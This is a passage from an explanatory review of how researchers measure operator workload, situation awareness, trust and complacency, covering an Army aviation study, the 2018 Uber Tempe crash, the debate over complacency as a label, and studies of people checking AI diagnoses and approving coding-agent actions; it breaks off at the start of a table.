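To measure workload, the researchers had the aviators complete the NASA Task Load Index after each session and took the unweighted average of its six scales. A tone and a light also prompted the aviators every 30 seconds to rate their workload from 1 to 10. The researchers recorded scores on the four tasks and a coefficient for how efficiently the aviators handled several tasks at once. They also included IMPRINT's estimate, which is based on the tasks and not the person, so two aviators doing the same combination of tasks get the same value however hard each finds it.

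The last two workload measures were physiological. A chest strap recorded the heartbeat. The time between beats varies in slow waves and in faster ones that follow breathing. The researchers divided the slow variation by the fast variation and treated a higher ratio as a sign of higher workload. A camera under the screen measured pupil size. The researchers expressed both measures as percentage changes from a five-minute rest period. Because pupils respond to light as well as mental effort, the aviators spent half of that period looking at each display.

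To measure awareness, the researchers froze the simulation to ask SAGAT questions, and they collected ratings on the three parts of the SART questionnaire after each session. They also used the camera to record how evenly people spread their looks across the screen and how often they looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks. They counted higher values on both as better awareness, but someone who is lost may also look around a lot. They also counted a higher SART demand rating as better awareness, although the SART formula subtracts demand.

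To measure trust, the researchers asked aviators to rate how well the automation worked and how well they understood it. They also measured how much the aviators used it, and what share of their looking at each task happened while that task was automated. They adjusted all these measures for the aviators' answers to an earlier questionnaire on general trust in automation. Less looking counted as more trust, which the researchers treated as a good result. Researchers who study complacency might call the same behaviour too little checking, especially when the automation is right only about 80 percent of the time.

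### Conclusions that conflict with the averages

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload (p = 0.002, effect size 0.35) and harmed awareness (p = 0.005, effect size 0.29), the opposite of what they had expected. They also concluded that voluntary handover improved awareness (p < 0.001, effect size 0.58) and trust (p = 0.002, effect size 0.34). Handover had no significant effect on workload, and transparency had none on trust. They recommended opaque displays with voluntary handover as the default for Army aviation.

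These results come from tests that combine all the measures in a group. Such a test can show that two conditions differ, but only the individual measures show which is better. The table gives the main individual measures, averaged from the published figures for the four combinations. The p-values are adjusted for the number of measures tested.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | p | Forced | Voluntary | p |
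|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Load Index (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | 0.77 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 0.49 |
| Workload rating during task (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.56 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | <0.001 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Score for responding to lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | 0.001 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 0.48 |
| Radio score | 54.7 | 58.7 | 0.56 | 44.3 | 69.2 | <0.001 |
| SAGAT: perceiving (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
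| SAGAT: understanding (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.64 | 0.84 | <0.001 |
| SAGAT: foreseeing (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | <0.001 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

Only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly between the displays. With the transparent display, aviators handled several tasks more efficiently and responded to the lights slightly better. Their workload ratings hardly changed. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −3 to +2 points for the change in the Task Load Index, so a large increase is unlikely. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that transparency raised workload.

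The error probably arose when the researchers interpreted a formula that distinguishes the two displays. They had reversed the sign of the multitasking measure so that higher values meant more workload. The formula gives this measure a large positive weight, so a high result should mean poor multitasking, but they read it as good multitasking. They made a similar mistake with awareness, where the formula gives foreseeing events a negative weight. They reported that opaque displays helped people foresee events, but the average score for foreseeing them was more than twice as high with transparent displays. Swapped column labels can't explain both mistakes, because the columns correctly show better understanding with opaque displays.

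The overall tests also look doubtful. Vogl and colleagues reduced the ten workload measures to seven components, but their published statistics match a test on a single score per person. If they had tested all seven components together, the same effect size would give a p-value of about 0.3 for the effect of transparency on workload. The same calculation for the other overall tests leaves only the effect of handover on awareness clearly significant.

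Voluntary handover seems to have helped people understand what was happening, although they did slightly worse at perceiving it. One of the understanding questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Aviators who had operated the switches themselves would remember this better, even if they understood nothing else better. A question about the future was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with flying. Questions like these make it hard to know how far the awareness results would apply in a cockpit.

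The evidence on trust is weaker. Ratings of the automation's performance did not differ significantly, averaging 4.2 out of 7 with voluntary handover and 4.0 with forced handover. The only significant difference was for the fuel task, where 13 percent of looking took place during automation with voluntary handover and 26 percent with forced handover (p = 0.049). This may partly reflect more automated time rather than less trust, because the program controlled how long tasks stayed automated in the forced sessions.

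### Using a second task to measure spare capacity

The aviators did better with the transparent display without reporting more effort, but this doesn't show how much capacity they had left for an emergency. Researchers can measure spare capacity by adding a secondary task. In the most common version, they tell people to maintain their performance on the main task and do the secondary task only as well as that allows. Slower or missed responses on the secondary task then show that the main task leaves less capacity free.

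Suppose a pilot responds to a light in 0.6 seconds when doing nothing else, 0.9 seconds while flying with display A and 1.4 seconds while flying with display B. If the pilot flies equally well with both, display B leaves less spare capacity. The researcher needs to measure each task alone first, because otherwise a slow response might reflect a slow pilot or a difficult light task.

O'Donnell and Eggemeier also describe a version with the priorities reversed, in which people protect the added task and the researcher checks whether the main task gets worse. In a 1964 experiment, pilots in a simulator flew with either ordinary instruments or a pictorial display. They flew equally well with both, even when they also had to read out digits at a slow rate. When the digits came faster, they flew worse with the ordinary instruments but not with the pictorial display, because reading the digits used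 up the spare capacity that had masked the difference.

A secondary task mainly measures the kind of capacity it shares with the main task. Watching for a light competes with reading instruments, but may compete much less with moving a joystick. People may also neglect the main task despite their instructions. Researchers can reduce that risk by using a low-priority part of the real job, such as a routine radio call, as the secondary task. The workload prompts in the Army software were similar, because the software recorded how quickly aviators answered each one and whether they missed it. Vogl and colleagues did not include these response times among their workload measures.

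### When performance, ratings and body signals disagree

The Army's two physiological measures gave conflicting results. During the sessions, the aviators' pupils were 5 to 10 percent wider than at rest, which suggests more effort. But their heart ratio was on average about 16 percent lower than at rest, which by the researchers' interpretation would mean that doing four tasks at once was less demanding than resting.

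Body signals can mislead because they respond to more than mental work. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* describes a case where people's heart rates rose because they were squatting. Some signals don't rise steadily with difficulty. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes a study of the video game Pong in which pupils widened as the game got harder, then narrowed at the hardest levels, while scores fell throughout. The same pupil size could therefore come from an easy game or one that had become too hard.

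Pupils were also about 4 percentage points narrower with the transparent display than with the opaque one. The p-values for pupils and heartbeats appear to be swapped in the published table. Based on the effect size, the p-value for pupils should be about 0.03 before correction for the number of measures and about 0.10 afterwards. The narrower pupils could mean slightly less effort, or the extra panel may have brightened the screen in a way the rest period didn't fully correct for.

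Ratings and performance can disagree too. In *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, Yeh and Wickens (1984) found that ratings depend heavily on how many tasks people are doing, while performance depends more on whether those tasks compete for the same mental resources. Two easy tasks may therefore feel harder than one difficult task, even though people do them better. This may be why the Army ratings hardly changed, since all four sessions involved the same four tasks.

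*Measuring aviator workload using EEG* points out that experts may also understate their workload to avoid seeming unable to cope. The Army aviators' average of about 61 is well above the average of 42 that Hertzum found across published studies, so they were willing to report considerable workload. They could still have understated it by the same amount in every session, but that would not affect the comparison between displays.

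Matthews and colleagues accept that poor measurement explains some of this disagreement, but not all of it. Averaging conflicting measures may cancel out a real effect, and picking one after seeing the results lets a researcher support almost any conclusion. It is better to choose the measure beforehand, based on the practical question. Researchers should measure performance to find out whether pilots make more mistakes. They need a secondary task or a staged emergency to find out whether pilots could cope with an emergency. Ratings matter most when the question is whether pilots will put up with the job for eight hours.

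The way the measures disagree can also help researchers interpret the results. When workload ratings rise but performance stays the same, people are probably working harder to keep up, and the design may fail under extra pressure. If performance improves with no change in ratings, as with the transparent display, the design has probably helped. When only a body signal changes, the researcher should first rule out movement, light and breathing as causes.

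### Whether awareness falls as workload rises

Awareness might fall as workload rises because a busy person has less time to look around and think ahead. Endsley and colleagues found that awareness fell by about 20 percent on average in their unmanned-vehicle experiment, which measured workload with both ratings and a secondary task. Unexpectedly, the relationship between awareness and workload varied greatly from person to person. Awareness was correlated with only one of the two workload measures for half of the participants, with neither for another 30 percent, and with both for the remaining 20 percent or so.

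Some of this variation may be due to chance, because a correlation is hard to detect in one person's few sessions. But adaptive automation that treated high workload as a sign of poor awareness could be wrong about many of its users, even if the relationship held on average.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* reports a much more stable relationship between workload and awareness. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a drone while other vehicles closed in on the car and drone. They used screens, a vest that vibrated to signal where each hazard was, or both. Workload and awareness appeared to be linked in all six conditions, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.90.

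However, these correlations are between the Task Load Index and the demand part of SART, not the awareness score. The same people rated how demanding the task was and how unstable, complex and variable the situation was, and those two ratings would probably agree whether or not they knew where the hazards were. Each correlation also compares different people, so people who tend to give high ratings on every questionnaire strengthen it. It can't show that a person's awareness falls when their workload rises.

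The SART formula then turns high demand into low awareness. Averaged over the three kinds of display, the awareness score was 3.8 points lower for the drone than for the car. The published ratings show where the difference came from:

| Part of SART | Car | Drone | Effect on awareness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (added) | 16.1 | 14.3 | −1.8 |
| Supply of attention (added) | 18.4 | 21.0 | +2.6 |
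| Demand on attention (subtracted) | 11.1 | 15.7 | −4.6 |
| Awareness score | 23.5 | 19.7 | −3.8 |

The overall score fell for the drone only because the demand ratings are subtracted from it. Without them, the score would have been slightly higher. People did report understanding the drone's situation less well, which could be a real loss of awareness.

The participants also reported the number, location and order of the hazards. The researchers could have checked these answers against the simulation, but they used the ratings to analyze awareness. This matters because participants rated their awareness higher with the vest and no screens than with the screens alone. The vest may have improved their awareness, or its simple vibrations may just have made them feel more confident.

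The Army results are useful for comparison because they include both factual questions and ratings. SAGAT scores for understanding differed by 0.20 between forced and voluntary handover, yet Task Load Index scores differed by less than one point and SART ratings did not differ significantly. Even if the questions favoured people who had operated the switches, what people knew could change greatly while how hard they said they were working barely changed.

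### Estimating all three without questionnaires

An adaptive system can't interrupt a pilot every minute for ratings. Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, tried to estimate those ratings from what people did as they worked. At the University of Colorado, 15 people each completed 12 simulated dockings with a space station. In the last 20 seconds of each docking, they chose one of two voltage settings with advice from an automated system that was right 75 percent of the time.

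The researchers took one measure of each state from these tasks. For trust, they timed how long people took to confirm the voltage, since someone who trusts the advice should decide sooner. For workload, they used a secondary task in which people pressed a button when a light changed colour, but only if they had time to spare from the docking. They measured how long the light stayed on as a share of the maximum possible time. For awareness, they counted how often people called out changes in distance and fuel at the right time.

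The researchers then built statistical models to predict people's answers to questionnaires on trust, workload and awareness. The table shows how well the models predicted the answers of people whose data had not been used to build them. For trust and awareness, 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. For workload, the figure is the share of predictions within one level of the person's actual answer on a ten-level scale.

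| Information in the model | Trust | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one measure from the task | −0.02 | 56% | 0.01 |
| Task difficulty, performance and similar information added | 0.18 | 71% | 0.51 |
| Personal background also added | 0.48 | 75% | 0.23 |

Kintz and colleagues found that the measures alone were nearly useless for predicting trust and awareness. The better predictions came mostly from other information. The best trust model included only one background item, the monitoring subscale of the 2019 complacency questionnaire, so it still needed a questionnaire, though people could complete it before starting work. Adding background information to the awareness model made its predictions worse for people whose data had not been used to fit it, probably because the model had fitted peculiarities of the small sample.

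The best awareness model for new people used the difficulty setting, tracking errors, joystick movements and the number of dockings completed, but not the callouts. It predicted scores on the SART questionnaire, which subtracts demand, so knowing how difficult the docking was would help predict the score even if it revealed nothing about what the person knew. Kintz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of SART but chose it because their trials were too short to interrupt.

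The same laboratory has since developed models based on body signals that are meant to work in real time and for people whose data was not used to train them (*Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*, 2025). But any model trained on people's ratings of their own awareness will reproduce errors in those ratings. If an operator feels fully aware but has misread the situation, even a perfect model of the ratings will predict high awareness. Festa and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing brain recordings with SAGAT answers instead of awareness ratings.

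## The 2018 Uber crash and complacency as an explanation of accidents

Researchers running an experiment choose their measures in advance, but accident investigators start from the outcome and must use whatever records survive to work out how well someone was monitoring. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

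The case is better documented than most because cameras and computers recorded both the car and the operator. Most of the evidence appears in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a US agency that investigates the causes of accidents but has no power to decide who is legally liable.

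### What the car detected

The car, a Volvo with Uber's sensors and software, was driving itself at about 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her. Each change discarded the record of where she had been, so the software could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians who might intend to cross away from a crosswalk.

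| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
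| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Full braking 1.2 seconds before the impact would have stopped the car in about 68 feet, and about 73 feet remained. The brakes were capable of this in principle, but Uber had limited the software to weaker braking.

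Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

### What the operator was doing

A camera facing the operator recorded the whole trip, and investigators reviewed the 39 minutes on public roads to see where she looked. While the car was moving, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for almost 11 minutes, or 34 percent of the time. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap earlier on the stretch of road where the crash happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

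The camera footage did not show what she was looking at. It did show her putting a phone in the console before the drive, and the streaming company's records showed a television show playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

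The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with a clear view of Herzberg 243 feet ahead. The investigators calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. That limit seems too short, because they appear to have subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact, although a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. Based on distance, the driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

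But someone supervising an automated car has to do more in that time than an ordinary driver. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator would first have had to decide that the car was not going to brake by itself. Some of the people who failed to take over in the 1999 driving-simulator experiment may also have been waiting to see whether the car would respond.

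### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber's rules required operators to monitor the road continuously, with their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and prohibited phone use while driving. Managers could check the camera recordings but seldom did unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Company policy was to dismiss anyone who did this, but Uber dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine.

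Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had watched recordings of this operator before the crash. She had never been disciplined and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made the notes easier and the change let it run more cars. The NTSB criticised this for adding to the operator's work and removing a second observer. Losing the observer probably mattered more in Tempe, since the operator had not needed to use the tablet for 19 minutes. A colleague in the next seat might have noticed Herzberg, and would certainly have noticed that the operator was watching a television show.

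### Probable cause and the courts

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency", all of which the NTSB attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the fact that the pedestrian, Herzberg, crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

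Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the board's three members approved this unanimously. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, nevertheless called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors in legal cases, calls this division of causes surprising because the board accepted that people monitor automation badly. If almost anyone would eventually stop watching, the company that relied on constant watching seems at least as much of a cause as the person who stopped. The board could reply that the operator didn't just let her mind wander, but chose to play a show that she knew the rules forbade. That is a good reason to hold her partly responsible, but it doesn't explain why the board placed Uber second, when the company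 had already caught 18 operators with phones.

Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What the investigators measured and what they inferred

| Statement | Evidence | Does it depend on the crash? |
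|---|---|---|
| The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving | Video of her face | No |
| She was watching a television show | Phone in the console, streaming records, unused tablet | No, but the camera never showed the screen |
| She monitored less than she should have | Video compared with Uber's rules | No |
| An attentive operator would probably have avoided or softened the crash | Tests of visibility and braking | Yes |
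| Reliable automation had made her complacent | Earlier research and her experience of the route | Partly |

The first and third statements would still be true if Herzberg had crossed a minute later and nobody had been hurt. They also meet Moray and Inagaki's requirement for a standard of monitoring. Uber's standard of constant attention may have been unrealistic, but looking away for 26 seconds would fail almost any standard for supervising a car at that speed.

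The last statement is about why she looked away, which the video can't show. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that she had completed the route 73 times and attributed her behaviour to "Automation complacency!" He also wrote that she had spent 34 percent of the time looking at her phone, although the video shows only that she looked towards where the phone was.

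His explanation is plausible, but people also use phones in cars that have no automation. If reliability was the cause, she should have looked away more as the uneventful trips added up, and more than when she drove the same car by hand. Uber's cameras may have recorded enough to check this, but the NTSB reports no comparison with her earlier trips or with other operators.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

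The NTSB mentions the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket in June 1995 as an earlier case of complacency. Soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and the autopilot steered by the estimates. The receiver sounded a brief alarm, then showed the change only in small letters on its display. About 34 hours later the ship was 17 miles off course and hit a shoal, but nobody was hurt.

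The officers on the *Royal Majesty* plotted the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the faulty receiver and did not compare it with the ship's independent radio-navigation system. An observer who counted their checks might have called them conscientious. A camera that tracks gaze might help with an operator who looks away from the evidence, as the one in Tempe did, but it would not have helped on the ship, where the officers were looking at evidence that could not reveal the fault. Calling both failures "complacency" therefore gives little idea of what to fix.

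### How complacency entered accident reports

Complacency began as a category for sorting incidents. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and controllers, defined it in 1976 as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An analyst applying this definition had to judge what a pilot had felt and whether the pilot's assumption was justified, usually from an account written after something had gone wrong.

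In 1981 Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, asked whether the term "complacency" was useful for air safety and called for experiments. The 1993 flight-simulation experiment was a response to that kind of doubt.

The experiments did not settle what "complacency" means in an accident report, and the NTSB's account defines it in three ways within two pages. A footnote repeats the old definition, a state of mind, and adds a newer one, insufficient attention to an automated system. The main text defines complacency as a drop in performance that results from inadequate monitoring.

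### The charge that these are folk labels

Dekker and Woods (2002) criticised methods that divide work between people and machines according to what each does better, including the 2000 model of types and levels of automation. They argued that automation transforms people's work, so designers can't replace a person with a machine and leave the rest unchanged. Their title, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

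Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, turned to the concepts themselves, with complacency as their main example. A folk model is an everyday explanation that sounds scientific. They made three charges against such models:

- **They swap one label for another.** Calling a missed failure "complacency" does not break it down into anything more specific that a researcher could measure.
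- **No observation can prove them wrong.** If a pilot who misses a failure was complacent by definition, and one who catches it was not, no result could ever count against the explanation.
- **People stretch them too far.** A term that describes people watching gauges in a laboratory ends up explaining accidents of many other kinds.

They proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do.

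In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that situation awareness, mental workload and trust can all be measured through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and that computer models can add to these measures. They insisted that the concepts are distinct from performance. Researchers who measure awareness separately can predict that it will affect performance and be proved wrong. They also accused their critics of factual errors about the 2000 model. The accusation had some merit, because that model starts from the premise that automation changes what people do.

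Bakdash and colleagues later found a weak correlation between awareness and performance. This clearly supports the claim that the two are distinct, but it is awkward for the claim's defenders because it also means that awareness does not predict performance well. The first charge is also still partly justified when different measures of the same concept disagree, as Matthews and colleagues found for workload.

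The 2008 reply did not defend complacency itself, and the best defense of it comes from experiments. Parasuraman's group predicted the effect of constant reliability in advance, and the results could have contradicted the prediction. The Berlin studies counted the checks people skipped before the automation made any mistake. The second charge does not apply to either set of experiments, but they defend the concept only where someone has measured monitoring separately from the outcome, and accident reports often lack such a measurement.

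### The critics' later answers

In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) rejected De Winter's defence of these concepts as tools for prediction. Dekker called the defence an evasion because investigators and courts treat the concepts as real. Dekker also repeated the psychologist John Flach's 1995 warning about circular reasoning, in which investigators attribute a person's loss of awareness to complacency when that loss is their only evidence of complacency.

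Dekker gives several examples of the consequences. In 1996, 85 percent of reports from Australia's transport safety investigators referred to a loss of situation awareness. Prosecutors argued that one operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. A coroner also attributed an American air strike that killed three British soldiers to a loss of situation awareness.

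After an accident, anyone can find a fact that the person involved did not know. Dekker therefore regards lost awareness as just the difference between what that person knew then and what the investigator knows now. This is a serious objection to using the term after an accident. It applies less to SAGAT, where the researcher chooses the questions in advance and asks them before anyone knows how the session will end. Dekker also goes too far in claiming that Moray and Inagaki had shown complacency to be "nonsense". Moray and Inagaki had asked for a standard of good monitoring, which researchers and employers can supply.

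Most recently, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) broadened the critics' case in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, arguing that the field treats variation in how people work as a defect to remove through training, procedures, design and automation. In their view, systems function only because people adapt to situations that designers did not foresee. They distinguish "work-as-imagined", how others suppose a job is done, from "work-as-done", how people really do it. They suggest that designers ask workers about the obstacles they face and the stupidest thing the organisation makes them do.

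### Both sides applied to the Tempe crash

The critics' first charge fits the NTSB's finding that the operator's prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency" well. If complacency means paying too little attention to the automation, the finding explains her inattention by her inattention. If it means a state of mind produced by reliable automation, the finding does explain something, but the investigators had no separate evidence of that state.

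The objection that labels such as complacency cannot be proved wrong is weaker in this case. Comparing earlier recordings of the operator could have shown that she looked away just as much on her first trips, before she had much experience of the car, or just as much when driving by hand. Either result would have counted against complacency as the explanation.

The critics' most important charge is that the concept of complacency shifts blame onto the operator, and the evidence for this is mixed. In the official statement of causes, the word "complacency" appears only in the criticism of Uber for having no adequate way to deal with it. The sentence that lists the operator first among the causes uses the approach Dekker and Hollnagel had recommended and describes her behavior. Avoiding labels for states of mind therefore doesn't stop investigators from blaming the operator, and a prosecutor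 with a video and streaming records hardly needs such labels. Using the concept may even have helped her, because it presents her inattention as something her employer should have expected.

Landsberg's statement is a better example of the third charge because it also applies "Automation complacency!" to Uber's decision to remove the second person from the car. The managers who made that decision were not watching an automated display. They changed the staffing after a period without serious trouble, and preventing such a decision takes different measures from keeping a driver's eyes on the road.

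The 2008 defence works best for the operator's gaze, which the camera recorded independently of the crash. It is much weaker for workload and situation awareness. Nobody measured her workload, and the evidence that she was unaware of Herzberg is that she was looking down and did not react until just before the impact, so saying she had "lost situation awareness" would add nothing to those observations.

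The distinction between imagined and actual work helps explain Uber's part in the crash. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them to expect this. Yet the software's designers had not included such crossings among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian. Uber also assumed that operators would hover over the controls and watch a familiar route for hours. Asking them how they managed this might have revealed the problem sooner than relying on a policy booklet. But Hollnagel and Dekker's view of variation as an asset doesn't fit the operator's streaming of a television show, which did not help the system work.

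### Cameras that watch the driver

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and added a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the weaknesses in oversight.

The same problem affects ordinary drivers whose cars can steer and keep their distance but still need constant supervision. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the board asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect whether drivers of such cars are paying attention. US regulators have mostly acted through investigations and recalls. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings its Autopilot system gives to inattentive drivers.

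In January 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, escalated an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise after fatal crashes in which cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. In the eye-movement studies, people could look straight at a hazard without registering it, so even a perfect camera can't guarantee that a driver is ready to brake.

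European Union regulations adopted in 2023 require a system that warns distracted drivers in new car models from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the system must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds.

In Tempe, such a warning would have come about 2.5 seconds before the impact. The operator would have had roughly 1.3 seconds to look up, see Herzberg and brake fully, which is barely enough. The warning might have helped more earlier in the trip, when her 26-second look away would have triggered it. But 16 of her 23 looks away in the last three minutes were shorter than three seconds and would not have triggered it. A driver who looks up every few seconds can follow much of a television show without hearing a warning. To detect this, the system would also have to add up the time spent looking away, as the investigators did after the crash.

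## People checking the work of AI assistants and agents

A driver who supervises an automated car knows where to look, but when someone checks a diagnosis or a program that an AI system wrote, an error could be in any line, and the lines around it usually read well.

Many AI assistants are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Some work as agents, which also take actions such as editing files or running commands on a computer. Studies of their users mostly test for automation bias, a term that the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced in the 1990s in research on pilots. Fewer studies measure workload or situation awareness.

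### Wrong advice to physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that taught them to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references.

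Half of the physicians got the six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of them. A registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

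| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were equally hard, first-choice accuracy was about 62 percent when the advice was wrong, almost 29 points lower than when it was correct. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors did not affect the others, accuracy fell by about 41 points among those who consulted it.

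Automation bias explains only part of this drop. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show how well the physicians would have done alone. If they would have got 75 percent of the diagnoses right without help, correct advice would have raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong advice would have lowered it by about 13. More than half of the gap between the groups would then come from the benefit of correct advice, which only one group received.

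A third group without AI would separate the two effects. Researchers can also ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. It counts how often wrong advice makes someone abandon a correct judgement. This measure isolates the harm done by wrong advice, but people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to mislead than those who see the advice first.

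The trial's original registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists only scores on the answers as outcomes, with no measure of workload, situation awareness or checking. The researchers intended to treat a larger gap in scores as stronger automation bias, the kind of inference Moray and Inagaki objected to. A physician who copied the advice without reading it would get the same score as one who compared it with the case for ten minutes and was persuaded. To tell the two apart, researchers could hide the test results until a physician clicks on them, as the Berlin group did with its life-support readings, and count how many of the needed results each physician opened.

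Sánchez describes larger drops in accuracy in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product but actually simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Experience gave partial protection, as it did for pilots in the flight simulation.

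### How supervision of coding agents changes with experience

Programmers were among the first people to supervise AI agents at work. Anthropic's agent Claude Code normally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, until Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. Users could instead approve all actions automatically and interrupt the agent if something seemed wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines records of how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, around the time of Claude Opus 4.5.

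Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on permission requests. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent in a practice environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. Anthropic doesn't name the model, but this matters less here because the researchers chose the command.

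Agents also submit code to other people. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a pull request is a proposed change that a reviewer can comment on, ask to have changed or approve. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in the first seven months of 2025. The agents were GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

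| | Less experience | More experience |
|---|---|---|
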